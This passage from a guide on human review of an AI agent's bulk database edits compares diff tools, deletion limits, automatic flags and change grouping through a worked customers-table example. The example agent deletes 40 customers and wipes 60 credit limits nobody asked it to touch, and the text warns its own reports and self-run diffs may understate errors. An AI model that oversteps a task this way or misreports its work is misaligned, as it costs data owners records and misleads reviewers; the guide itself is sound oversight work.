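UPDATE `customers` SET `country`='GE' WHERE `customer_id`=23917;
```

The statement doesn't contain the old value, so a reviewer who reads only the patch can't notice the Georgia error. DoltHub also suggests importing data from another database, comparing it in Dolt, and generating the statements that would update the original. A company that runs ordinary MySQL could get Dolt's diffs this way and keep its live data where it is.

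DOLT_QUERY_DIFF compares the results of any two queries. According to DoltHub, it works by brute force, and its running time grows with the square of the number of rows. Comparing two results of 120,000 rows each could take over 14 billion comparisons. It is better suited to short results, such as the number of customers per country before and after the change.

People who don't write SQL can use Dolt Workbench, a graphical program that highlights changed tables in yellow and can hide unchanged rows. DoltHub claims in *Safe Agent Writes in Workbench Demo* that no other program can display large diffs instantly, and mentions tables with 26 million rows. Even if true, the claim is weak evidence about bulk changes because it doesn't include the number of changed rows, which is what matters to a reviewer. Dolt skips unchanged data, so a huge table with seven changed rows is an easy case.

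The main limit of all these functions is that they only work on data stored in Dolt. DoltHub describes Dolt as a drop-in replacement for MySQL, but few companies will replace a working database just to get better diffs. Dolt's slow reads in the BranchBench tests are also a reason to try it on a copy of the data first.

### data-diff and Reladiff

data-diff comes from Datafold, a company that sells data comparison. Datafold archived the project on 17 May 2024. The program still runs, but nobody fixes bugs in an archived repository, and old recommendations for it are still online. In an undated article, Datafold itself presents data-diff and audit_helper as two free, open-source ways to run a data diff.

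One of data-diff's original developers started Reladiff, a fork (a separately developed copy) of data-diff. Reladiff is the better choice of the two for new work. Anyone can copy an archived repository, so a team should check whether any other fork has had its own releases before relying on it.

A comparison of the live table with a test copy looks like this (the database addresses are invented):

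```
reladiff postgresql://live/shop customers \
         postgresql://test/shop customers \
         -k customer_id -c country -c credit_limit -c city
```

The output has a minus line with the old values and a plus line with the new ones:

```
- 51206, France, 8000, Lyon
+ 51206, FR, NULL, Lyon
```

These lines don't mark which values changed, so readers have to find the wiped credit limit themselves. With `--stats`, the program prints totals instead, which here are 40 rows found only in the first table, 8,000 updated rows and 111,960 unchanged rows.

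The `-c` options name the columns to compare in addition to the key. If the reviewer forgets them, the program compares only the keys and reports just the 40 deletions. The reviewer could easily mistake that output for a complete diff of a small change.

### audit_helper

dbt, from the company dbt Labs, is a widely used program for building derived tables. Each table has a file of SQL code, which dbt calls a model. audit_helper is a free package of macros (pieces of code that write longer queries) for comparing two tables in the same warehouse. *How to not lose your mind when auditing data*, the post that introduced it, recommends the macros for use during development but not after that.

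*Audit_helper in dbt* (Marcon, Bergo Dias and van Bellen) describes the typical use. A company moves old code into dbt and wants to know whether the new table has "(pretty much)" the same contents as the old one. Every difference there is a possible error, so a high percentage of matching rows is a good sign. But an agent's change is supposed to produce 8,000 differences, and a match percentage doesn't show the reviewer whether they are the right ones.

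The macros vary a lot in how much compute they use, so it makes sense to start with the one that uses the least. The quick identity check hashes each table and returns only whether the two are the same, but it works only on some warehouses. The reviewer already knows that the customers table has changed, so the check is more useful for tables that the agent had no reason to touch, such as orders.

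The next tool, compare_which_relation_columns_differ, shows whether each column differs. It would show a difference in country, as expected, and in credit_limit, which should make the reviewer suspicious.

compare_queries counts the rows that agree in every chosen column. With the before state as A and the after state as B, the customers change would give:

| IN_A | IN_B | COUNT | PERCENT_OF_TOTAL |
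| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| true | true | 111,960 | 87.47 |
| true | false | 8,040 | 6.28 |
| false | true | 8,000 | 6.25 |

The agent left 93.3% of the customers unchanged, but the first line shows 87.47% because each modified customer counts once in the second line and once in the third. The same double counting affects the example in the article by Marcon and colleagues, where 1,966,215 matching rows make up 97.65% of the total. The output also counts deletions and modifications together. The reviewer can tell that the table shrank by 40 rows, but the same counts would result from 100 deletions, 60 additions and 7,940 modifications.

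Marcon and colleagues advise comparing about five columns first and adding more once those match well. This saves time when a team is looking for the cause of a known mismatch, but stopping early is risky when the team is reviewing an agent's work, because the agent may have damaged a column the team never compared.

compare_column_values looks at one column at a time and sorts the rows under seven labels. If every customer had a country and a credit limit beforehand, four of the labels would contain rows:

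| Label | country | credit_limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Perfect match | 111,960 | 119,900 |
| Values do not match | 8,000 | 0 |
| Value is null in B only | 0 | 60 |
| Missing from B | 40 | 40 |

This output shows the lost credit limits more clearly than any other ready-made output in this section, because it labels values that became empty separately. It does so because code that combines tables often leaves unwanted empty values when the keys don't match. A related macro, `compare_all_columns`, compares the values in every column, so the reviewer doesn't have to guess which column to check.

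compare_and_classify_query_results comes closest to a row-level diff. It labels each row as identical, modified, added or removed, and prints examples of each kind, 20 by default. Twenty typical modified rows would contain about one Georgia row and probably no wiped credit limit, so the reviewer may want to raise that number.

Version 0.12.0 added this macro and the quick identity check, with a warning that users should treat them as "v0" because they might still change, according to NewReleases' copy of the release notes, *github dbt-labs/dbt-audit-helper 0.12.0*. Development since then seems slow, as the latest version was only 0.12.1 when 0.12.0 was 14 months old. Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software, lists the licence as Apache 2.0, which allows commercial use.

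### SQLMesh's table_diff

SQLMesh is an open-source alternative to dbt. It keeps several environments next to each other, such as prod for the tables in use and another for a proposed change. If the agent had changed the code behind a derived table called sales.customers, the reviewer could compare the two environments like this:

```
sqlmesh table_diff prod:agent_fix sales.customers --show-sample
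```

SQLMesh joins the two tables on the key. Two joined rows are a full match if they agree in every column and a partial match if at least one value differs. For the customers change, SQLMesh would report 111,960 full matches, 8,000 partial matches and 40 rows that exist only in prod. This is easier to read than the output of compare_queries because it counts each modified customer once and deletions separately.

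SQLMesh also reports the percentage of joined rows in which each column matches. That would be about 93.3% for country, 99.95% for credit_limit and 100% for city. A hurried reviewer could take 99.95% for a good result, when it means that 60 customers have lost their credit limits. SQLMesh shows old and new values side by side, but only for a sample of rows.

### dbt's compare-changes view

dbt Labs has two features called "compare changes". The one described in dbt Labs' *Compare changes during development* is part of an extension for the code editor VS Code and is still in beta. A developer edits a model and clicks Compare. The extension builds the new version of the table and compares it with an earlier one, usually from production. The results appear in four tabs:

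| Tab | Contents | For the customers change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Overview | totals | 40 keys removed, 8,000 rows modified |
| Primary keys | added and removed records | the 40 deleted customers |
| Modified rows | details of modified rows | Germany → DE and so on |
| Columns | changes to columns | country and credit_limit |

The extension compares one model at a time and can't yet handle models written in Python. It uses the developer's credentials and the company's warehouse, which usually charges for computing time. In June 2026, only Enterprise customers could use the beta, according to dbt Labs' *Compare changes in local development*. By the end of August, all users of the extension had a 14-day trial, after which they need a free account or a local file describing the earlier state.

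This view is for the person making the change. The extension keeps the results in the editor's memory and doesn't post them where a colleague would approve the code. If an agent edits the model, the person supervising it in the editor can look at the tabs, but a second reviewer has to run the comparison again.

The other feature is for that second reviewer. It runs whenever somebody opens or updates a pull request, compares all modified models with production, and posts a summary as a comment next to the code, according to dbt Labs' *Advanced CI*. The details are in a Compare tab on dbt's website. The feature works with BigQuery, Databricks, Postgres and Snowflake, and requires an Enterprise-tier plan, according to dbt Labs' *Continuous integration jobs in dbt*. To compare individual records, it also needs a declared primary key or a test for unique values. Without one, dbt Labs warns, the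 user gets the error "Primary key missing".

According to dbt Labs' *Announcing advanced CI*, the summary gives changes as a percentage of the whole table. For the customers change, it would show 6.7% modified and 0.03% removed. The 0.03% is 40 customers whom nobody had asked the agent to delete, but few people would worry about such a small percentage.

dbt Labs stores at most 100 records per modified model for the Compare tab's preview, so at least 7,940 of the 8,040 changed customers would be missing. It keeps these records for up to 30 days, after which the website reports that the data has expired. A company that needs later evidence of what the reviewer saw before approving has to save it separately.

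To save time, many teams build only part of a table for the comparison, such as the last seven days, and dbt then reports all the older rows as deleted. Setting a column called event_time restricts the comparison to the period that both versions cover. All users of the company's dbt account can see the stored records, which may include unmasked data that the warehouse normally masks for some users. dbt Labs advises restricting access or using synthetic data, which is worth considering for a table with credit limits.

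### Datafold's hosted diff

Datafold now concentrates on its commercial service, which compares tables within one database or across two and shows totals, column differences and individual rows in a browser. It can also work out which derived tables a code change affects. With audit_helper, someone has to set up each comparison by hand.

Agents can also call the service, so an agent can compare its own result with the original before it asks for approval. In the customers example, the agent might then have noticed the 40 deletions and restored those customers. The comparison would have helped less with the Georgia error, because an agent that treats GE as correct would count the 340 conversions in the diff as successes. The reviewer shouldn't rely on a comparison that the agent set up, since the agent may have left out a column or used the wrong base version. The reviewer can easily rerun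 it with every column included.

Datafold argues that a test for accepted values can't replace a diff, because such a test doesn't check whether each value is in the right place. All 340 wrong rows in the Georgia error would pass this kind of test, because GE is a valid country code.

### The tools compared

None of these tools produces a complete review of the customers change by default. Their differences matter most to a reviewer who doesn't write SQL. In the table, "column counts" means the number or share of rows in which each column changed.

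| | Dolt | data-diff and Reladiff | audit_helper | SQLMesh table_diff | dbt compare changes | Datafold hosted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Operation counts** | yes, rows and cells | yes, with `--stats` | yes, with the classify macro | yes | yes | yes |
| **Column counts** | with a query | only within one database | yes | as percentages | column changes in a separate tab | yes |
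| **Old and new values** | on one line in SQL, on two at the command line | on two lines | in sample rows | side by side in sample rows | in the Modified rows tab | side by side |
| **Row limits** | none unless set | none unless set | 20 examples of each kind by default | sample only | 100 stored records per model in the pull-request version | optional sampling |
| **Cross-database use** | no, data must be in Dolt | yes | no | no | no | yes |
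| **Need for a key** | no, but without one updates look like deletions plus additions | yes | for most macros | yes | yes, for individual records | yes |
| **Licence** | Apache 2.0 | MIT | Apache 2.0 | Apache 2.0 | commercial, with a free option in the editor | commercial |
| **Maintenance** | active | data-diff archived in May 2024; Reladiff continues as a fork | slow, some macros still "v0" | open-source project; Fivetran bought its maker in 2025 | editor version in beta | commercial service |

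## Checking totals and setting automatic flags

The tools compared above can show that 40 customers are missing and that 60 credit limits changed, but whether those numbers are alarming depends on the task. Forty deletions would be a good result if the task was to remove 40 duplicate customers. The reviewer therefore needs to write down the expected numbers before opening the diff. Someone who sees "8,000 modified" first will probably accept it as reasonable and not work out that it should have been 8,540.

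### Expected and actual totals

Most expected numbers come from the before state. In the customers example, a query on the live table for countries that are not two-letter codes returns 8,540 rows, assuming the 40 deleted customers all had country names. The task was to convert those rows and do nothing else. The reviewer should get the number from the database rather than the agent's report, because an agent that overlooked 500 rows is likely to report only 8,000 to convert.

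If the average credit limit is 6,000, the comparison looks like this:

| Check | Expected | Found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rows added | 0 | 0 |
| Rows deleted | 0 | 40 |
| Rows modified | 8,540 | 8,000 |
| Rows with a new credit_limit | 0 | 60 |
| Rows with a new city | 0 | 0 |
| Empty credit limits | 0 | 60 |
| Total of all credit limits | 720,000,000 | 719,400,000 |
| Countries outside the code list | 0 | 500 |

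The count by operation shows the 40 deletions, and the count by column shows the 60 erased credit limits. The agent modified 540 fewer rows than expected because it deleted 40 customers and never touched another 500. The expected number of changes in every other table is zero.

The total of the credit limits fell by 600,000, of which 360,000 came from the erased limits and 240,000 from the deleted customers. That is less than 0.1% of the total, so a check that tolerates a 1% difference would miss it. The average limit didn't change, because SQL ignores empty values when it computes an average, and both groups happened to have the same average limit as the whole table. Checking the total also misses errors that cancel out, such as +1,000 in one row and −1,000 in another. Counting the changed rows in the column catches both errors.

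DoltHub recommends reading its own diffs in much the same way. An import needs a closer look if it was expected only to add rows but the diff also contains modifications, or if empty values appear where there should be none. Ethos' *Building a Custom Diff Test for DBT in CI* (2024) describes how the company automated this step. Its ordinary dbt tests caught duplicate rows and unexpected values but missed subtler errors. On every pull request, the company now compares selected tables with their production versions and posts a comment showing the difference in row counts and the number of mismatches in each column. Ethos says this has increased its confidence in its changes, but it doesn't report how many errors the comparisons have found.

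Counts can be right when the values are wrong. Krasnik (2021), in *What to Look for with Data Diffs*, a guest post on Datafold's blog, gives the example of a bug fix that should replace empty values with a calculated number. The expected number of rows changes, but every new value is 1. To notice that, the reviewer has to compare the distribution of values (how often each one occurs) before and after the change.

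For the customers table, the distribution is the number of customers in each country. It would immediately show if the agent had changed every country to DE, but it helps much less with the Georgia error. Before the change, 340 rows have "Georgia" and perhaps 6 have GE. Afterwards, 346 have GE. This looks correct to a reviewer who is checking that each name became a code. Somebody in sales might know that the company has hardly any customers in the country of Georgia and question the 346. The other checks in the table give even less indication of the error.

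### Rows that should have changed

The shortfall in modified rows tells the reviewer that the agent left something out. The diff doesn't contain those rows, so the reviewer has to find them with a query on the after state:

```sql
SELECT n.country, COUNT(*)
FROM customers_new n
LEFT JOIN country_codes c ON c.code = n.country
WHERE c.code IS NULL
GROUP BY n.country;
```

This check compares each customer's country with a list of valid codes and counts the values that aren't on it. It catches UK (the official code is GB), which a search for values longer than two letters would miss. It also counts customers with no country, whom the more obvious condition `country NOT IN (...)` silently skips.

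Grouping the result by value can reveal the cause. If most of the 500 rows have "Deutschland" or "España", the agent probably worked from a list of English names, and it can easily convert the rest.

The same approach works whenever the task implies a condition that the finished table must meet. If the task was to deactivate all customers without an order in the past two years, the reviewer can search the after state for active customers whose last order is older than that. A request such as "correct misspelled city names" has no such condition, because nobody has a complete list of the misspellings. The reviewer can then find omissions only by also looking at some unchanged rows.

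### Fixed limits

A flag is an automatic mark on a row, a column or a whole change. The simplest kind is set when a count exceeds a fixed limit. Several expected numbers from the table above can serve as limits: no deletions, no changes outside the requested column, and no new empty values. Another useful limit is zero broken references. If the agent worked on a copy without foreign keys, a query for orders with no matching customer would return the deleted customers' orders.

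Companies have used deletion limits in directory synchronisation for years. Microsoft Entra Connect, for example, copies changes from a user directory on a company's own servers to one in Microsoft's cloud. If an administrator deselects the wrong part of the company directory, the program treats everyone in it as gone and prepares to delete them from the cloud. According to Microsoft, if more than 500 deletions are waiting, the program by default stops before deleting anything and sends an e-mail. The administrator can then list the affected accounts. The default limit was 500 in 2016 and still 500 in June 2026.

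A blog post by an administrator, *deletion threshold in office 365 or azure ad connect* (2016), describes a false alarm that wasted some time but caused no data loss. The administrator had deliberately deselected parts of the directory with over 600 users, but all of them remained in the cloud. The administrator forced another synchronisation and restarted the server, without success, before noticing a status message that the deletions had exceeded the threshold.

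A limit of 500 would not have stopped the 40 deletions in the customers example. Microsoft advises setting the limit according to the size of the organisation, but for an agent's change it should depend on the task. Converting country codes should not delete any rows, so the limit for that task should be zero. The program also counts only the deletions in one synchronisation cycle, which Microsoft puts at 30 minutes. An agent that deleted 400 rows every half hour would never reach the limit, so the count should cover the whole task.

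A limit also catches only the types of change it counts. In Entra Cloud Sync, a related product, the protection for groups prevents only the deletion of the group itself, according to Microsoft's *Accidental delete prevention*. An error that removed all of a group's members would presumably get through.

It also matters how much an override lets through. To accept a large deletion in Entra Connect, the administrator turns the protection off, lets all waiting deletions through and turns it on again, so anything added to the queue in the meantime goes through as well. Microsoft's provisioning service, which manages accounts in other applications, has a narrower override. The service quarantines the job, and the "Allow deletes" button deletes the objects that triggered the limit, according to Microsoft.

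Microsoft gives no figures on how often the limit has stopped a real accident. There is better evidence for a limit in OpenStreetMap, a free map of the world that anyone can edit. In 2023, its operators restricted new accounts to 1,000 edits an hour on their first day, because vandals had been signing up and deleting thousands of objects. HeiGIT's *Analyzing the Changesets of OSM Newcomers* estimates the effect the limit would have had from January to October of that year.

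The limit would have stopped 3,304 of about 132,000 new users. OpenStreetMap had blocked only 294 (9%) of those 3,304 for vandalism. It had also blocked 601 users who would have stayed under the limit, though not all of them were newcomers. More than half of the users the limit would have stopped were taking part in humanitarian mapping, often at events where beginners trace buildings for an hour or more.

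The limit looks better if one counts changesets (groups of edits that one user makes in one session) instead of people. Of the 58,193 changesets that would have hit the limit, 39,978 came from just 134 accounts, all since deleted. OpenStreetMap's list of deleted accounts doesn't give reasons, so some of these users may have been harmless. But if most were vandals, the limit would have stopped a lot of damage, though it would also have annoyed many beginners. HeiGIT found that a limit of 2,000 edits would have affected 312 humanitarian mappers instead of 1,904 and still caught most of the changesets from deleted accounts. A company with a record of past bulk changes can test a proposed limit the same way before turning it on.

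### Business rules and outliers

Business rules check whether the values make sense together. Wikidata, a free database of facts edited mostly by volunteers, publishes lists of statements that break its rules. *Building Automated Vandalism Detection Tools for Wikidata* (Sarabadani, Halfaker and Taraborelli, 2017) gives the example of a cat listed as the spouse of a human. Krasnik recommends writing a few rules for each change, based on who or what it should affect. If a new calculation should apply only to users in a trial, the reviewer searches the diff for users outside the trial and expects to find none.

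A business rule is also the first check so far that has a good chance of exposing the Georgia error. Customers in the same city should normally have the same country:

```sql
SELECT city, COUNT(DISTINCT country) AS countries
FROM customers_new
GROUP BY city
HAVING COUNT(DISTINCT country) > 1;
```

If some customers in Atlanta already had the code US, the city now has two countries and appears in the result. Cambridge and Valencia also appear, because they exist in more than one country. Every city with one of the 500 unconverted names appears too, so it is better to fix those names first. The rule misses a city if all its customers came from the same source and had "Georgia" as their country, because they all have GE now. A list of cities with their countries would catch these errors too, but somebody has to obtain and maintain it.

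Somebody has to think of a business rule before it can catch a mistake. A reviewer who writes a rule about cities and countries, for example, probably already suspects that a place name could be ambiguous. It therefore helps to keep the rules written after earlier mistakes and run all of them on every later change.

Outlier flags mark values or changes that are unusual compared with the rest, without anyone having to predict the error. A common version marks numbers more than three standard deviations from the mean. If the numbers followed a bell curve, this would mark about 0.27% of correct rows, or 22 of 8,000. Credit limits don't follow a bell curve, because a few large customers have very high limits, and those customers would set off the flag every time. Comparing each new value with the old one works better. A limit that rises from 5,000 to 50,000 is worth checking whatever limits other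 customers have, because somebody may have misplaced a decimal point.

Outlier flags are good at finding isolated errors, but agents also repeat the same error. "Georgia → GE" is 340 of the 8,000 modifications, or more than 4%, and is probably more common than most of the correct conversions. A flag for rare patterns would mark two customers correctly changed from "Andorra" to AD long before it marked any Atlanta customers wrongly changed to GE. It would work better on the 60 erased credit limits, which are less than 1% of the modified rows, but the column count already shows those.

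### How many flags are false alarms

A flag that catches 90% of wrong rows and marks only 2% of right ones can still produce mostly false alarms when few rows are wrong. If 10 of the 8,000 modified rows are wrong, it marks 9 of them and about 160 right rows, so only about one marked row in 19 is wrong.

The share of flags that mark a real error is called precision. If there are *w* wrong rows and *r* right rows, and the flag marks a share *s* of the wrong ones and a share *f* of the right ones, then

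precision = (*s* × *w*) / (*s* × *w* + *f* × *r*).

The same flag gives very different results depending on how many rows are wrong:

| Wrong rows among 8,000 | Wrong rows flagged | Right rows flagged | Precision | Wrong rows missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 160 | 0% | 0 |
| 10 | 9 | 160 | 5% | 1 |
| 60 | 54 | 159 | 25% | 6 |
| 340 | 306 | 153 | 67% | 34 |

With 340 wrong rows, two out of three flags are correct, even though the flagging method is no better. So a vendor's claim that "80% of our alerts are real" means little unless the vendor also reports how common errors were in the test.

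The calculation treats each row separately, which is too simple for an error like the Georgia one. The 340 rows are so similar that a flag will often catch nearly all of them or none. An average of 306 could come from a flag that catches all 340 nine times out of ten and none the tenth time.

A precision of 5% is low, but it is very good for putting the most suspicious rows at the top of the queue. If 10 rows are wrong, the reviewer has 169 flagged rows to read, which takes 14 minutes at 5 seconds a row, and finds 9 of the 10 errors if they are recognisable. Somebody reading rows at random for the same time would find 0.2 errors on average.

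The same flag would not work for blocking changes. If a single flagged row blocked a change, almost every correct change of 8,000 rows would be blocked, since each would have about 160 false flags. To let 95% of correct changes through, the flag could mark no more than one correct row in about 156,000. Few statistical checks are that accurate. Fixed limits can be, because a correct conversion of country codes doesn't delete any customers or change any credit limits.

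This suggests that a flag should block a change if a correct change could not have triggered it, as with unrequested deletions, changes in unrequested columns, new empty values in a required column, broken references and codes that aren't on the list. Flags for outliers, and for business rules with known exceptions such as Cambridge, should only sort the queue. Sarabadani and colleagues make a similar distinction for Wikidata, saying that a program that undoes edits automatically needs a precision of 90 to 99%, whereas a queue for human review can tolerate low precision. Blocking an agent's change is less drastic than undoing it, since a person can still let it through, but people will learn to click past a block that is usually wrong.

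The number of flagged rows can also be used to flag the whole change. If earlier changes show that a check flags about 2% of correct rows, an 8,000-row change with no errors should have around 160 flags, give or take 25. A change with 459 flags, as in the last line of the table, clearly has something wrong with it. A change with 10 wrong rows would have about 169 flags, well within the normal range. False flags tend to cluster, so the normal range is wider than this and has to be estimated from past changes.

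### Hit rates in OpenStreetMap and Wikidata

OpenStreetMap and Wikidata use flags to check large numbers of edits and have published some of the results. They check edits after publication, mostly to find vandalism by people, so the results apply only partly to an agent's change waiting for approval.

OSMCha flags suspicious OpenStreetMap changesets. *Spatiotemporal Analysis of OpenStreetMap Editing Activities in Japan Using the OSMCha* (Seto, 2026) lists 60 reasons the tool flags a changeset, such as deleting more than 1,000 objects, coming from a user with fewer than five edits, or drawing roads that cross without a junction. The tool flagged 34% of 740,038 changesets in Japan from 2022 to 2025. That is too large a share for reviewers to assume that each flagged changeset is probably wrong, and Seto does not estimate how many were wrong.

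The share fell from 40.7% in 2022 to 28.8% in 2025, but Seto attributes most of the fall to changes in the rules. One rule, about invalid changes to an object's description, produced over 11,000 flags in 2023 and none in 2025. A company that tracks the share of flagged rows in its agents' work could likewise mistake a rule change for progress unless it records which rules were in force. Older data can also become hard to check. According to the OpenStreetMap Wiki, OSMCha now shows only changesets from January 2023 onwards, to save costs.

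Flags based on size are of little use for bulk changes by agents. OSMCha flags a changeset as a "mass modification" when it modifies more than 200 objects and modifications make up over 70% of it, according to an older version of its PyPI documentation, *Python package to detect suspicious OpenStreetMap changesets*. The customers change would trigger this rule whether it was right or wrong, and so would nearly every other change meant for this kind of review.

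Mapbox, a company that uses OpenStreetMap, reports in *Can we validate every change on OSM* (2018) that its team reviewed 80,000 changes a day, flagged 1,000 to 2,000 of them and fixed more than 200 defects. If each defect came from a separate flag, 10 to 20% of the flags were right. Mapbox adds that OpenStreetMap's own contributors fix half of the issues, but it isn't clear whether the 200 include those. If they don't, the share of correct flags could be about twice as high.

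TomTom, which makes navigation maps, uses machine learning to flag suspicious edits, and in 2026 it asked volunteers to check them. Priscilla's announcement for TomTom, *New MapRoulette challenge*, said that initial reviews had found 60 to 65% of the flagged edits to be wrong. In the discussion that followed, one volunteer put the share of real problems at 17%, and another corrected this to 41% (39 of 94 completed tasks). Chance or different reviewers may explain part of the gap between 41% and TomTom's figure. One volunteer looked at two flagged edits and found that both were first contributions by new mappers, one apparently well-intentioned and the other doubtful. The volunteer concluded that nobody could settle either case without visiting the place.

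Research figures need more conversion because precision depends on the share of bad changes in the test set. Tempelmeier and Demidova (2022), in *Attention-Based Vandalism Detection in OpenStreetMap*, tested several methods on changesets, half of which were vandalism. OSMPatrol, an older rule-based system, caught 96% of the vandalism, but their figures imply that it also flagged about 82% of the harmless changesets. Their own model, Ovid, caught 83% with a precision of 80%, which means it flagged about 20% of the harmless changesets. At those rates, its precision would drop to about 4% if one changeset in a hundred were vandalism.

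Vandalism on Wikidata is even rarer. In a random sample of 500,000 human edits from 2015, Sarabadani and colleagues counted about 620 as vandalism, or one in 800. Their model caught 89% of it and cut the edits that people had to review by 98%. A patroller who reads the remaining 2% would find vandalism in about one edit in 18. That is close to the precision of the flag with 10 wrong rows, but the model still saves volunteers most of their work.

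Catching the last few bad changes requires much more reviewing. In *Graph-Linguistic Fusion*, Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2025) tested a newer model that converts each Wikidata edit into text and scores it with a language model. People would have to review 4% of the edits to catch 70% of the vandalism, 9% to catch 90%, and 29% to catch 99%. With the model Wikidata was using at the time, they would have had to review 55% to catch 99%. Even an experienced editor, whom the team asked to judge 1,000 edits, was unsure about 245 of them.

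Much of these models' success comes from information about who made an edit. Sarabadani and colleagues say theirs relies heavily on user characteristics, and when Tempelmeier and Demidova removed user information from Ovid, its precision fell from 80% to 67%. In an agent's bulk change, the same agent made all 8,000 modifications, so user information can't help distinguish one row from another. The content of the edits may help instead. A version of Trokhymovych and colleagues' model that used only content did about as well as one that used only the user and other background data. But they had nearly five million edits and used other people's reverts to identify the bad ones, and most companies have nothing comparable for their customer records. They also excluded edits made by programs, so their results provide little evidence about batches.

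Wikidata has a separate tool for batches, EditGroups. It labels each batch with the actions, languages and properties involved, so that people can spot problems without reading single edits, according to EditGroups' *Batch tagging*. A property is roughly equivalent to a table column. These labels resemble the count by column, but EditGroups checks only a sample of the edits whose summaries don't reveal their content. This sampling relies on a batch doing much the same thing throughout, so it can miss a property that appears in only a few edits. A sample of 50 from the customers change would miss the credit_limit column about two times in three. A database can count every row in seconds, so there is no reason to accept that risk in a data diff.

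EditGroups also counts how many edits in each batch other people have undone, because a high number suggests that the whole batch is faulty. EditGroups' *Reverting batches* explains that the count includes only one way of undoing an edit and leaves out the "rollback" and "restore" functions. Those two functions accounted for 78% of the reverts of vandalism in the sample that Sarabadani and colleagues studied, so the count could be far too low. The tool can also miss edits if it loses contact with Wikidata for too long, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *The EditGroups tool needs new maintainer(s)*.

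This kind of summary can't catch a wrong value that is still valid. In *Download reversions?*, Rachel_Helps describes adding data to about 2,400 Wikidata entries after matching names to people, partly with the data-cleaning program OpenRefine. At least several hundred of the matches were wrong, and other users noticed some of them and reverted the edits. Every wrong edit had the same form as the right ones and pointed to an existing entry, just as GE is a real country code.

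## Grouping thousands of changes into a few rules

Most of the 8,000 modified rows in the customers example repeat changes found in other rows. If the diff contains "Germany → DE" 1,900 times, the reviewer only has to decide once whether DE is the right code for Germany. Rows that share the same change form a change group. Reviewing groups instead of rows can cut review time from 11 hours to less than one, but a wrong decision about a group applies to every row in it.

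### Grouping by old and new value

The simplest method groups rows by the old and new value in one column:

```sql
SELECT o.country AS old_country, n.country AS new_country,
       COUNT(*) AS changed_rows
FROM customers o
JOIN customers_new n ON o.customer_id = n.customer_id
WHERE o.country IS DISTINCT FROM n.country
GROUP BY o.country, n.country
ORDER BY changed_rows DESC;
```

Suppose the result has 180 lines, which take half an hour to read at 10 seconds each. Some of them are:

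| old_country | new_country | changed_rows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Germany | DE | 1,900 |
| France | FR | 1,240 |
| Georgia | GE | 355 |
| Andorra | AD | 2 |

Suppose 15 of the 7,600 correct conversions are for customers who really live in the country Georgia, whom the example has so far ignored. The Georgia line then covers 340 wrong rows and 15 right ones. A reviewer who checks each line against the official codes will approve this one, unless 355 Georgian customers seems like too many.

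Splitting the group by another column can expose the error. If the table also has a column for the US state, filled in only for American addresses, the line becomes two:

| old_country | new_country | us_state | changed_rows |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Georgia | GE | GA | 340 |
| Georgia | GE | (empty) | 15 |

Splitting every group this way adds few lines, as long as the query only checks whether the state is filled in. In tidy data, rows in the "United States → US" group always have a state and rows for other countries never do, so the 180 lines become 181. Splitting by city would also expose the Georgia error, but it could produce thousands of lines. The best column to split by has few values and is related to the column that changed. For a change to currencies, that might be the country of the shop that took the order.

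Without the split, reviewing groups for half an hour could be less useful than reviewing single rows for the same time. At 5 seconds a row, a reviewer could read 360 random rows of the diff. If the diff includes the city, about 15 of those rows would show a customer in Atlanta or Savannah with the code GE, and the reviewer could notice the error in any of them. In the list of pairs, the error appears only once, without the city.

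The query also covers only the country column. The 60 customers who lost their credit limits are mixed into groups such as "France → FR", so the reviewer has to repeat the query for each column that changed. Credit limits vary widely, so grouping them by exact pairs of old and new values could give dozens of lines. Grouping them by whether the number rose, fell, appeared or disappeared works better, and gives a single line for the 60 lost limits. Deleted rows have no new value, so they need a different grouping, such as by country or registration date.

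Old values that were changed to more than one new value are also worth checking. If "Korea" became KR in 90 rows and KP in 4, the agent either used other information to tell the rows apart or made a mistake.

### When every value is different

Grouping by value pairs doesn't help when nearly every value is unique. If an agent reformats 8,000 phone numbers, the query returns about 8,000 pairs. The reviewer can group them by format instead. *CLX* (Jin, Cafarella and colleagues, 2018) describes a program that replaces each run of characters with its type and length, so that 734-422-8073 becomes "three digits, hyphen, three digits, hyphen, four digits". The user picks the desired format, and the program writes one find-and-replace rule for each of the others, so 8,000 phone numbers may need only a handful of rules.

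The team compared CLX with Flashfill, an Excel feature that works out a transformation from a few examples and shows only the results. When the data grew by a factor of 30, the time users needed to check the result grew by a factor of 1.3 with CLX and 11.4 with Flashfill. In a second study, CLX users were about twice as successful at understanding what the transformation did. The developers ran these tests themselves, but the first result is unsurprising, since more phone numbers don't necessarily mean more formats.

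Grouping by format doesn't show whether the values are right. All the new country codes, including the wrong GE, are two capital letters, so the whole customers change would have one output format. Jin and colleagues warn that people who check only the format of the output can't tell whether the logic behind it is correct. In their example, Flashfill handles one list of phone numbers perfectly, but in another list it turns "+1 724-285-5210" into "(1) 724-285".

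*Unsupervised String Transformation Learning for Entity Consolidation* (Deng, Tao and colleagues, 2017) describes a method that groups proposed replacements by the transformation they use. For example, "Lee, Mary → Mary Lee" and "Smith, James → James Smith" go in the same group because both swap the first and last name. A person approves or rejects each group, starting with the largest. On 17,497 address records, 100 of these decisions standardised 75% of the values that needed it, and 99.5% of the replacements were correct.

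That is an impressive result for 100 questions, but the team was cleaning data, and their program leaves alone any values the reviewer doesn't have time to check. If someone reviewing an agent's change runs out of time and clicks Approve, the unread groups go live with the rest. To get the same safety, the reviewer would have to approve only the groups they had already read.

Deng and colleagues also argue that large groups are more likely to be correct because real differences in format recur, unlike coincidences. Like outlier flags, this reasoning fails for repeated mistakes such as the Georgia error. A footnote in the paper mentions that "St" in an address can mean Street or Saint, which could cause a similar mistake.

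Language models can write the shared transformation as a program. *TabulaX* (2024) describes a system that takes a few example pairs (four in its walkthrough), works out what kind of transformation they need, and writes it in Python that a person can read. When the goal is to join two tables, the output doesn't have to be exact, because the system can match each result to a similar value. A reviewer checking whether a rule reproduces a change should require an exact match, because different values can differ by only one letter, as DE and GE do.

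### Recovering a rule from changed numbers

Sometimes an agent changes numbers according to a formula that the reviewer doesn't have. He, Meliou and Fariha (2024), in *CHARLES*, present a prototype that tries to recover the formula from the before and after states. Their example is a table of nine employees whose bonuses changed from one year to the next. In 2016, everyone received 10% of salary. The last column here shows what each person would have received in 2017 if all the bonuses had simply risen by 6%:

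| Employee | Degree | Years of experience | 2016 bonus | 2017 bonus | Increase | With 6% for all |
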